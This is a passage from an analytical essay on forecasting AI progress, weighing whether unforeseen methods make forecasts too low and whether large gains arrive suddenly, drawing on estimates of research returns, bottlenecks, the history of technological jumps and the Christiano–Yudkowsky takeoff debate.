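The median, the figure with equal chances on either side, stays at 4x. The mean rises to 0.7 × 4 + 0.15 × 40 + 0.15 × 1, or about 9x. If the forecaster had published 4x as her average, her figure would have been less than half the mean. If she publishes 9x, she will be too high 85% of the time.

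The average time, however, suggests slower progress. It rises from 3 months to nearly 4, because a year-long delay adds far more time than a 40-fold speed-up saves. Leaving out the two unforeseen cases therefore makes a forecast of speed too low and a forecast of dates too early. Whether the omission makes AI progress look too slow depends partly on whether one forecasts speed or dates, even though the possibilities are the same.

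The mean also depends heavily on how large a speedup the unforeseen method gives, which nobody knows. If it gives 400x instead of 40x, the mean rises to 63x, while the median stays the same and the average time falls by about a day. Someone preparing for the worst should care about that 15% chance, but can't tell from the argument whether it should be 15% or 2%.

Professional forecasters already make allowances of this kind. In August 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published a pilot study in which experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple in pace by 2029. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave it 8%. Those figures may be too low, but both groups did consider the possibility of acceleration.

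### Obstacles that a smart system can't decline

Yudkowsky expected the surprises to be mostly upward because a rational agent takes the good options it discovers and leaves the bad ones. That reasoning holds for options but not for obstacles, which an agent can't simply decline. If every known route to a better model requires a three-month training run, a smart system faces the same delay as anyone else until it finds another route.

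In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad describes two obstacles that he thinks enthusiasts for an intelligence explosion underrate. One is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where people catch the easiest fish first and wait longer for each one after that. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

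Thorstad considers the reply that AI researchers will be smarter than human ones. He grants that they will be better at keeping up with a large body of knowledge, and that the difficulty of doing so is one cause of the decline. But he says the main cause is that any sensible researcher makes the easy discoveries first and leaves the harder ones, so replacing human researchers with AI won't remove it.

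He is right that a smarter researcher will also run out of easy discoveries, and probably sooner. It is less clear that humans have already made the discoveries that are easy for a different kind of mind. Specialists had missed GPT-5.4 Pro's proof about primitive sets, for example. If AI research has overlooked similar ideas, the first AIs to do that research will make some easy discoveries before they run out too.

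Thorstad's example of chips also shows that harder ideas needn't slow progress. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling throughout the eighteen-fold decline because companies kept increasing their research effort. The pace of progress depends on whether research effort grows faster than ideas get harder. When AI systems do the research, better AI means more research effort, so effort and difficulty can both increase faster.

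His argument that intelligence grows slowly even when its ingredients grow fast is also weaker than it looks. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in things like chess ratings and weather prediction. For chess, whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of beating a given opponent. If a program gains 400 points every ten years, its rating grows linearly, but its odds multiply by ten each decade. Neither scale is the true one, so the chess figures can't show that gains in intelligence must be slow.

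### Bottlenecks and ways round them

Thorstad's other obstacle is the bottleneck, a slow step that limits the whole process. Suppose an AI research project takes 100 days, with 80 spent writing code, reading papers and analysing results, and 20 spent waiting for experiments. If an AI does the 80 days of work 1,000 times faster but the experiments run no faster, the project takes 20 days plus about two hours, which is about 5 times faster than before. Making the AI a million times faster would save less than two more hours.

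A forecaster who knew about the 1,000-fold gain but not about the experiments would overestimate by a factor of 200. Thorstad thinks an explosion would require overcoming every bottleneck, and that some are bound to remain.

The natural reply is that a smarter system would work on shortening the experiments. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that feedback from AI doing AI research could overcome diminishing returns. They note that better algorithms have already made experiments and training runs more efficient. A smarter system could perhaps continue to shorten them. If it cut the 20 days of experiments to 2, the project would take just over 2 days and run 48 times faster. An unforeseen method that shortens the slowest step would speed up the project far more than one that shortens any other step, so a forecast that treats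 a bottleneck as permanent may be much too low.

Companies have recently got round one such obstacle. In 2022 Thorstad expected the slowing of Moore's Law to hold AI back. Companies have since bought far more chips, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. This expansion took money rather than insight, and it led to local opposition, which ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A forecast based on chip designs and algorithms would probably not have included that obstacle.

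Another kind of bottleneck is that some research has to happen in order. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, observes that a factory with twice the workers and machines can always do the same thing twice, but a laboratory with twice the resources gains almost nothing from making the same discovery twice. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led much of OpenAI's early work on language models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for their experiments.

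Forethought calls this wait the generation time, meaning the time a system takes to complete one loop of improving AI and using the improved AI. An AI can rewrite the software around it in seconds, though this improves only a small part of the system, but developing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades.

In Yudkowsky's example of engineers who run on the chips they design, computing speed becomes infinite at month 36. If no doubling can take less than 3 months, speed instead grows 8-fold in about 32 months and 16-fold every year after that. That growth would still be astonishing, but a forecaster who left out the 3-month minimum would have predicted infinite speed by month 36.

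### What a past rate already contains

These examples all extrapolate from mechanisms, whereas a trend already includes the effects of past surprises. Training a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, takes about 700 times less computing in 2026 than it did then. Probably no one in 2019 could have listed the improvements in algorithms that produced this gain, but a forecast that efficiency would grow 2.5-fold a year would have been about right.

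A trend also reflects the effort that went into it, which is easier to forget. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a system whose capability had been doubling every 18 months while human effort stayed roughly constant. Once the system applies its own growing ability to improving itself, its capability in his model reaches infinity in another 18 months. Thorstad objects that the effort put into improving chips had not stayed constant. By leaving out its growth, Bostrom made progress look far easier than it was.

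Returns to research, or r, correct for this by comparing progress with effort. The value of r is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles once. The important value is 1, because progress slows below it and speeds up above it. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run. If r is 1, each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes the same time. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research as the last and takes twice as long. If r is 2, each doubling needs only 1.4 times as much and takes about 0.7 times as long. This example leaves out crowding and experiments, but it shows why a small difference in r matters so much.

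People estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the past growth rate of research input. The growth in efficiency includes gains from methods that nobody foresaw, so a forecast based on r assumes that researchers will keep finding such methods at the same rate for a given amount of effort. Anyone who says the forecast is too low has to claim that smarter researchers would find more of them for the same effort, so that making researchers smarter is worth more than adding researchers of the same ability.

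### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates of r were above 1 for computer vision, for game-playing and similar systems, and for language models, though all were very uncertain. They also made an estimate using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Its computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model training grew about 3-fold. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research and staff for one-third, r is about 0.96.

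However, if the number of AI researchers grows while the chips stay the same, only the third of research input that comes from staff increases. Doubling the researchers raises research effort by only 26%. Ho and Whitfill allow for this by cutting their estimates of r to a third, which puts them all below 1. They also warn that the data are poor. OpenAI's researchers used ideas from universities, where effort has probably grown more slowly, and counting that effort would raise r.

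Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought took 1.2 as their central value for r in 2025, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts growth in both software efficiency and research effort at about 3-fold a year, which makes r equal to 1. It also lists other published estimates of software progress, from 1.5-fold a year in small training runs to 10-fold for the whole process of building a model. If research effort still grew 3-fold, the lowest and highest of these would give an r of 0.37 and 2.1, respectively.

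| Estimate | Basis | r |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, by papers | Papers published in three areas of AI | Central values above 1 |
| Ho and Whitfill, by company | OpenAI's staff and computing | About 0.96 |
| Ho and Whitfill, with chips fixed | The same, counting only growth in researchers | About 0.3 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Range of earlier estimates | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Software and effort both growing 3-fold a year | 1 |
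| The same, slowest software estimate | 1.5-fold a year | 0.37 |
| The same, fastest software estimate | 10-fold a year | 2.1 |

These numbers show that an error in r, a quantity people could in principle measure, changes a forecast as much as a large number of unforeseen methods would. They don't establish whether AI progress would keep accelerating or fade.

The value of r could also be too high for a reason unrelated to ideas. Past gains in algorithms came while computing for training grew 4- or 5-fold a year, and some of those gains seem to help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues show that, in an extreme case, better algorithms stop helping altogether once computing stops growing. A forecast based on past r would then include help from growing computing that a purely software-driven acceleration wouldn't get.

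### How strong the loop is now

We can't work out how fast AI is speeding up today from an r of 1 alone, because AI does only part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much research effort rises when models improve. They measure models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If each point raised research effort by 15%, that gain would double the effort, which at an r of 1 would double efficiency again. The loop could then sustain its own acceleration without more staff or chips.

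They estimate the actual figure from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies couldn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's own engineers reported a 4-fold gain. Over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, compounded.

In terms of Fermi's pile, this is a k of about 0.56, so the total levels off at about 2.3 times the original push. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4-fold figure is very likely an overestimate, which would make k smaller. But they took r as 1. Their fastest estimate of software progress makes r 2.1, and the same 9% would then put k at about 1.2, enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. Even with that higher r, k falls to about 0.6 if the true gain to engineers is 2-fold.

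The 9% is also an average over two years in which AI tools improved a great deal, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to keep rising. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Forethought also cautions that measurements over a limited stretch can't show whether growth will explode later, because the strength of the loop can rise or fall beyond that stretch.

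### Smarter researchers or more of them

Most models of an intelligence explosion count AI researchers but leave out how smart they are. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve very little, and that there is hardly any evidence on whether one researcher who is twice as smart contributes as much as two. Forethought describes these models as something of a lower bound, because an AI system that could multiply itself could instead make itself smarter if that worked better.

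The argument from unforeseen methods could add something here to a forecast based on r, and we can test it with a rough conversion between better systems and more copies. Cunningham and colleagues draw on an older study of how far extra computing while a model runs can replace extra training. On their reading, one extra point on the index is worth about 16% to 35% more computing to run the AI. Software progress that doubles efficiency lets developers either run twice as many copies or produce a system 4.5 points better. By this conversion, the better system is worth between 2 and 3.9 times as many copies.

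Making AI systems smarter seems to help research at least as much as running more of them, and perhaps nearly twice as much if one counts in doublings. The higher figure would raise an r of 1 to an effective value of almost 2, if AI systems did all the research and nothing else slowed them down. That is a real upward correction, but far smaller than the 40x in the invented example. Cunningham and colleagues call the underlying estimate out of date, and it combines two studies of different tasks and different generations of models. All of those models were far weaker than human researchers, so the figure may not hold for systems stronger than a human researcher.

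The correction is smaller while AI does only part of the work. If r is 1, then even at the generous end of this exchange rate, the cost of running AI researchers would have to reach about half of all research spending before the loop could sustain itself. No company publishes that share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing that its own AI systems use for coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

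### The record of forecasts

If forecasts that omit unforeseen methods tend to be too low, results should usually exceed them. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how AI would do on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard problems from programming contests. They forecast 14%, and AI systems reached 33%.

Other forecasts have overestimated progress. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues described AI systems speeding up AI research until they far surpass people by the end of 2027. In early 2026 the group judged that progress on the things they could measure had been about 65% as fast as forecast. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about eighteen months. The first year went more slowly than forecast even though the scenario described the acceleration in detail.

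In 2025, METR tested how AI tools affect the speed of experienced programmers working on software they know well. It randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 real tasks. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with AI, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The result doesn't seem to have held for long. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that returning programmers seemed to take about 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error that included no change. It thought this figure probably understated the benefit, since many programmers had become unwilling to do tasks without AI. In METR's survey in May, technical workers put their own gains at 1.4- to 2-fold. Cunningham and colleagues find such self-reports hard to interpret but think the upward trend is clear. Although the programmers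 in 2025 were too optimistic about that year's tools, a forecast for 2026 based on the 2025 result would probably have been too low.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had the list assessed in 2002, and fewer than half of the forecasts had come true on time. Kahn and Wiener foresaw pocket telephones, but they also expected artificial moons to light large areas at night. About 80% of their forecasts in computing and communications came true. Albright thought they did better there because those fields had steady trends to follow.

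Most of Kahn and Wiener's misses were inventions that failed to arrive, which suggests that they overlooked obstacles. But scoring a list of forecasts is biased toward finding misses of this kind, because assessors check only the inventions on the list. We therefore can't use these scores to estimate how often unforeseen methods turned up.

Extending a curve can also go badly wrong. Thorstad recalls a famous 1960 model in which world population, growing ever faster, would become infinite in 2026. The population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion. The growth rate began to fall within a decade of the forecast, as people chose to have fewer children.

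These cases don't show a general tendency to forecast too low. Judging from the recent ones, people may underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate how much it will change related work. That is a guess from a handful of cases, and people may remember them only because the forecasts missed by so much. None of the cases involved research by systems smarter than people, which is what the argument is about, so they can't rule out that forecasts about such research would be too low.

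Still, if experts keep forecasting less than half the score that AI systems go on to reach, as they did on LiveCodeBench Pro, they should roughly double their next forecast. If later results fall both above and below their forecasts, they have no reason to double again.

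## Whether large unforeseen gains arrive suddenly

A hundred unforeseen improvements of 1% each combine to a 2.7x gain, so a forecaster who missed them would end up wrong by the same amount as one who missed a single 2.7x improvement. But on a chart, the hundred small gains would make the line slightly steeper, while the single large one would appear as a step. The fifth premise, that the gains forecasters miss arrive suddenly, therefore depends on how improvements vary in size and on whether a large improvement has its full effect at once.

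### When one gain outweighs the rest

Improvements multiply, so they are easier to count in doublings. A 4x gain is two doublings, and a 1% gain is about a seventieth of a doubling. The total is then the sum of the individual gains, and we can ask what share of it came from the largest one.

The tallest of a hundred people accounts for little more of their combined height than anyone else does, but if one of them is a billionaire, he probably owns nearly all of their combined wealth. Statisticians say that wealth has a heavy tail, which means that very large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. The importance of large improvements likewise depends on how quickly improvements become rarer as they get larger. The table gives three invented cases, each starting with 1,024 improvements of the smallest size.

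| How common larger gains are | What researchers find | Largest gain's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Gains twice as large are a quarter as common | 1,024 of size 1, 256 of size 2, and so on up to one of size 32 | 1.6% |
| Gains twice as large are half as common | 1,024 of size 1, 512 of size 2, and so on up to one of size 1,024 | 9% |
| Gains four times as large are half as common | 1,024 of size 1, 512 of size 4, and so on up to one of size 1,048,576 | 50% |

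If doubling the size of a gain halves the number of gains, every size adds the same amount to the total. If the number falls by more than half, the small gains outweigh the large ones and progress looks smooth. If it falls by less than half, the largest gain can supply much of the total, however many small ones there are. This last pattern can't continue for long, because a gain can't be larger than the room for improvement.

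Yudkowsky expected a smarter mind to find larger jumps than he could imagine, and the table partly supports him. If a system tries four times as many ideas, its largest gain should be about twice as large in the first case and sixteen times as large in the last. But it also finds more small gains, so in the first case the largest gain's share of the total falls from 1.6% to 0.8%, and progress becomes both faster and smoother.

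### The sizes of past improvements in algorithms

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for the same problem. Just under half improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. In the fast-improving families, the work required by the first method usually grew exponentially with the size of the problem, and someone later found a method that avoided this exponential growth.

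One such problem is how to arrange a list of entries in a search tree so that looking them up takes as few steps as possible. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth found a method whose running time grows with the square of the number of entries, and in the same year Hu and Tucker found one whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of entries. For a million entries, Hu and Tucker's method is about 50,000 times faster than Knuth's, ignoring constant factors. Nobody has since found an exact method that scales better.

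Sherry and Thompson contrast these histories with computer hardware, which improved smoothly. Algorithms improved in "large, but infrequent" steps, and each family averaged only 1.44 steps after its first method.

This is weaker evidence for sudden gains than it sounds, because of how the improvements were counted. The record includes an improvement only if it changed how the work grows with the size of the problem. A method that halves the running time at every size doesn't count, however useful it is, so the record leaves out most of the small gains by design. It also covers only exact methods, which guarantee the right answer, and training a neural network gives no such guarantee.

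How much a method helps also depends on the size of the problem. For finding the closest match in a collection, the improvement since the first method is 15-fold with a hundred items and about 4 million-fold with a hundred million. A new method can therefore bring a modest gain when it is published and an enormous one later, as people move to larger problems.

Something like this seems to have happened in AI. The Transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the network design behind nearly all language models, replaced designs such as the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that the improvements it examined made language-model training about 3,360 times more efficient at the scale of 2023. The switch from LSTM to Transformer gave a gain of about 350x, or 72% of the total counted in doublings. Most of the rest was a 3.7x gain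 from better balancing model size against the amount of training text.

By this estimate, one gain outweighed all the others combined. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found a less extreme pattern. It used more than 200 published test results and found that the computing needed to reach a given performance had halved every 8 to 9 months since 2012. It put the Transformer's contribution at between 3x and 46x. At that pace there are about 14 halvings in a decade, so the Transformer would account for between 11% and 39% of them.

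Even if the larger figure is right, the Transformer didn't provide a 350x gain in 2017. In the 2025 study, all the improvements tested came to only about 7.9x together at a much smaller scale of training. The advantage grew as companies trained larger models, which took years. Researchers had also been adding attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, to older networks since about 2014. A forecaster in 2016 who listed the known ways to improve language models would probably have missed most of the Transformer's eventual value, yet much of that gain arrived gradually.

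### Jumps in the history of technology

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) describes AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in past technology. The researchers measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain. They looked at 38 trends (37 by another count in the article) and found ten events that each clearly added more than a century of progress at once.

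- The Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC, stood 62.5 metres tall, after the tallest structures had taken seven thousand years to go from five metres to thirteen.
- Conventional explosives improved from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong.
- The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship.
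- In 1919 the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

About a third of the trends had at least one such jump. Grace treats this as an upper limit, because the researchers picked many of the trends after people suggested they contained jumps. Jumps of this size accounted for 14% of the progress in the trends, and the average trend had one about every thousand years.

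Grace's explanations for the jumps matter more to the fifth premise than the totals do, because few of the jumps came from ideas that nobody could have listed. The *Great Eastern* seems to have been built because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea, and it lost money for years. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing, and by then they were much faster than ships.

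Intercontinental missiles were similar. A missile that coasts for most of its flight needs a very high speed to cross an ocean, so the first one to do it was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace writes that someone watching the progress of rockets could plausibly have predicted this jump. The clearest cases of jumps from something forecasters had missed are nuclear weapons and the superconductors of the late 1980s, which worked at temperatures physicists thought theory had ruled out.

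Some unforeseen methods also brought no sudden gain. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by accident, but AI Impacts found no jump in progress against syphilis in the United States, measured by cases or deaths, when doctors began to use it. Deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin came into wide use, and an earlier drug worked about as well for patients who could tolerate it.

The two AI trends in the survey contained no large jumps. Computer chess improved so steadily that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend in image recognition.

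AI Impacts writes in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that it has seen no argument that justifies expecting a large jump in AI more than in any other technology, though it considers the question open. But Grace's survey gives a reason not to rely on steady trends. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. More fast progress often follows a jump.

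### Hanson on lumpy progress

Hanson calls progress lumpy when it comes in a few large advances instead of many small ones. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that research clearly shows that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances. He allowed for exceptions, including nuclear weapons and the origin of humans, but saw no reason to expect AI to be one. His main concern was whether a single team could make an advance large enough to leave all the other teams behind.

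Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample. This successor to AlphaGo learned Go without human games and surpassed the programs that had learned from them. Hanson replied that one large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen. He added that two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

A rough calculation shows that he was right about this. Suppose big lumps come on average once every fifty years if AI is an ordinary field and once every five years if it is a lumpy one. A forecaster who starts with a 20% chance that AI is lumpy should raise that to about 29% if she sees exactly one big lump in a decade, and to about 80% if she sees exactly two.

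It is hard to agree on what counts as a lump. By 2021 Yudkowsky also counted OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought Yudkowsky greatly overstated how far even the Go programs had departed from the trend. He attributed the fast progress in Go to greater effort after a large company took over a problem that individual programmers used to work on.

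Hanson also proposed a test that doesn't depend on judging particular events. If AI research were lumpier than other research, a few papers should get an unusually large share of its citations. Researchers had found that citations are distributed in nearly the same way in most fields, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson expected recent machine learning to fit this pattern too. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that academic progress isn't lumpy in any field by this measure, and that AI is unlikely to be lumpy enough to arrive without much warning. His 2023 essay *What are reasonable AI fears* still called very lumpy advances "quite rare".

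Hanson himself raised the weakness in the citation test a few days later. Citations might depend on how an advance ranks in its field instead of how large it is. If the best paper in every field gets ten thousand citations, whether it made things two or 350 times better, the citations will look alike everywhere. Hanson thought this unlikely. But the Transformer's share of progress in language models, even on the lower estimates, suggests that AI research can be fairly lumpy, and direct measurements of efficiency seem a better guide than citations.

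A reader of the post also objected that small advances can add up to a sudden result. The many improvements that led to the first atomic bomb produced no explosive yield until, together, they produced 22 kilotons. Hanson's evidence concerns the size of researchers' steps, but the same steps can have a gradual or sudden effect depending on what the finished technology needs in order to work.

### Before the spectacular method, a slightly worse one

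Paul Christiano (2018) argues for smooth progress in *Takeoff speeds* without relying on a count of past advances. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will probably build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would still be very valuable, so people would use it and it would change the world before the better one arrived.

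He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so the definition requires several years of growth much faster than today's but well short of 100%.

The argument applies to unforeseen methods too. Suppose a future system finds a method nobody had imagined that makes AI research a hundred times more productive. If Christiano is right, a slightly weaker system will already have found a version worth 50x, and an even weaker one a version worth 25x. Once people have adopted those, the 100x version only doubles productivity.

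Going from 1x to 100x takes fewer than seven doublings. If they come six months apart, the rise takes a little over three years, and if they come a week apart, it takes less than seven weeks. Progress would be equally smooth in both cases, so Christiano needs a further claim about spacing to rule out the fast one. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes him as saying he thought the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI would be "years rather than months or decades". But in 2021 he also described AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, then doubling it again six months later and again after another three. If the gaps kept halving, they would add up to only a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* criticizes the vocabulary for a related reason, which is that a "slow" takeoff can be quite fast.

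So Christiano's argument counts against suddenness much more than against speed. It also depends on people using the weaker versions. In 2021 he granted that a very fast takeoff was likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or couldn't, and then one day became willing.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff speeds* line by line in September 2021 and then argued with Christiano in a long written exchange. He accepted that every advanced system has precursors, but objected that a precursor with 95% of the design need not have even 10% of the effect. An hour before Fermi's pile became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but produced hardly any power. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Chimpanzee brains have most of what human brains have, but chimpanzees can't build a rocket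 that gets a tenth of the way to the moon.

His summary was that some part of the process is always continuous, but "the real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways".

Christiano had already answered the chimpanzee example in his essay. He argued that evolution wasn't selecting apes for usefulness, and a quality that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should improve step by step. Yudkowsky replied that the history still shows a small change to a brain can make possible a huge range of abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for.

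Both points seem right. The human case shows that such a change exists somewhere among possible minds, but not that companies that test every new model for usefulness would cross the gap in a single step. They might release many models partway across it, as they seem to be doing now.

The Wright brothers are a weaker example of sudden gains than Yudkowsky suggested. He pointed out that they didn't first build flying prototypes that were 80% slower. By Grace's figures, their 1903 aeroplane could fly only a few hundred feet at about 30 miles an hour. Even if it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships. The jump in transatlantic speed came sixteen years later, after a series of publicly visible steps had made aeroplanes much better.

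Yudkowsky also objected to using the world economy as the measure, because he thought regulation and slow adoption would keep even very capable early AI from showing up in economic growth. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time when approval takes most of a year. He expected the economy to grow at about 5% a year until AI took over, with no period of rapid growth before then. If he is right about regulation, output could stay on trend and then change abruptly even though AI had improved smoothly.

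Christiano therefore expects AI to become gradually more useful in each field, to pass through the human range slowly on many tasks, and to attract so much investment that no single project can easily get far ahead. He also expects AI to make the whole research field twice as fast well before it makes it ten times as fast. Yudkowsky expects a string of impressive prototypes, abrupt jumps in what some of them can do, and little effect on total economic output. He said he was more confident about what happens after AI gets far beyond people than about the years before, which made it hard for them to find bets that would settle the question by 2025.

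AI companies report that their engineers work faster, but without a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development. This fits Christiano's picture of partial gains before complete ones, but it hardly counts against Yudkowsky's view, since he also expects useful precursors. *Continuity Assumptions* suggests that people's views depend more on how they are used to doing mathematics than on particular observations, and that clever people can usually reinterpret a single result to fit their existing view.

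### Jumps that depend on the measure

Some results from language models at first looked like the jumps that Yudkowsky expects. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On tests of multi-step reasoning, for example, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then improved quickly. Extrapolating from the smaller models' results wouldn't have predicted this improvement.

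In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how the tests are scored. Suppose an answer has ten words and a model gets credit only if every word is right. If it has a 50% chance of getting each word right, it gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand tries. At 70% per word it succeeds 3% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Accuracy on single words can therefore improve steadily while the test score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When they replotted the results with finer measures, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer, most of the curves became smooth. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that these finer measures follow a predictable curve as models grow.

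Coarse scoring doesn't account for every apparent jump in ability. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), tested models at intermediate stages of training on multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese. They measured accuracy, the probability given to the right answer, and the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth. All three began to improve only after the model's loss, its error in predicting the next piece of text, had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several finely graded measures of a small model, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together. However, an abrupt change in vocabulary is very different from a sudden gain in research ability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*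 (2025) reasonably concludes that whether a jump is real depends on the task and on how the model learns.

A jump in ability can still matter when a finer measure shows a smooth rise. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps on one measure and rises smoothly on another. For judging the speed of AI progress, the better question is which measure reflects how useful the system is.

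Suppose a research project has fifty steps and fails if any step goes wrong. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about one project in 200. At 95% it finishes one in 13, and at 99% it finishes six in ten. It would seem to become useful suddenly, as Yudkowsky would expect. Now suppose a person checks each step and redoes any that went wrong. On average she redoes five steps per project at 90%, two or three at 95%, and one every other project at 99%. The AI already saves her a lot of work at 90%, and she and her company have years to get used to it.

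An improvement in AI that is gradual for someone who can use partly finished projects is sudden for someone who needs finished ones. So far, people have been able to repair most of what AI systems get wrong in research. Gains could become more sudden if the work ran too fast for anyone to check, or if people couldn't tell which steps had failed. People are more likely to have trouble finding the failed steps when experts can't recognise a method as good, because the experts would have to test the result and couldn't correct it.

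### One test that leapt and an index that did not

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that shows the games to a model and carries out its moves.

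Some of the progress on this test came from changes to the harness alone. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings. On the day of Astra's release, ARC Prize likewise measured it at 99.9% when it used OpenAI's features for managing long histories. A forecaster who saw only the scores might have mistaken the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% for a leap in intelligence, though both scores came from the same model.

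The rise on the standard harness is large however it is plotted, but it may have been steady. If we treat the score as a chance of success and convert it to odds, the odds rose about 86-fold from March to July, or roughly threefold a month, and then about 3.9-fold in the six weeks to September, slightly less than threefold a month. The same scores look like a sudden jump when plotted as percentages but like steady growth when plotted as odds. Three points can't establish a trend, though, and a small error in the first score would change the result. ARC-AGI-3 also had no earlier trend from which a score could depart, and its designers chose puzzles that AI systems found hard, so progress on it was always going to start near zero.

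Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the rate of about 15 a year since 2024. But an index that combines many tests can rise smoothly even if scores on every test in it jump. Suppose an index averages fifty tests, and each week a different one goes from 0% to 100%. The average will rise by two points a week for almost a year.

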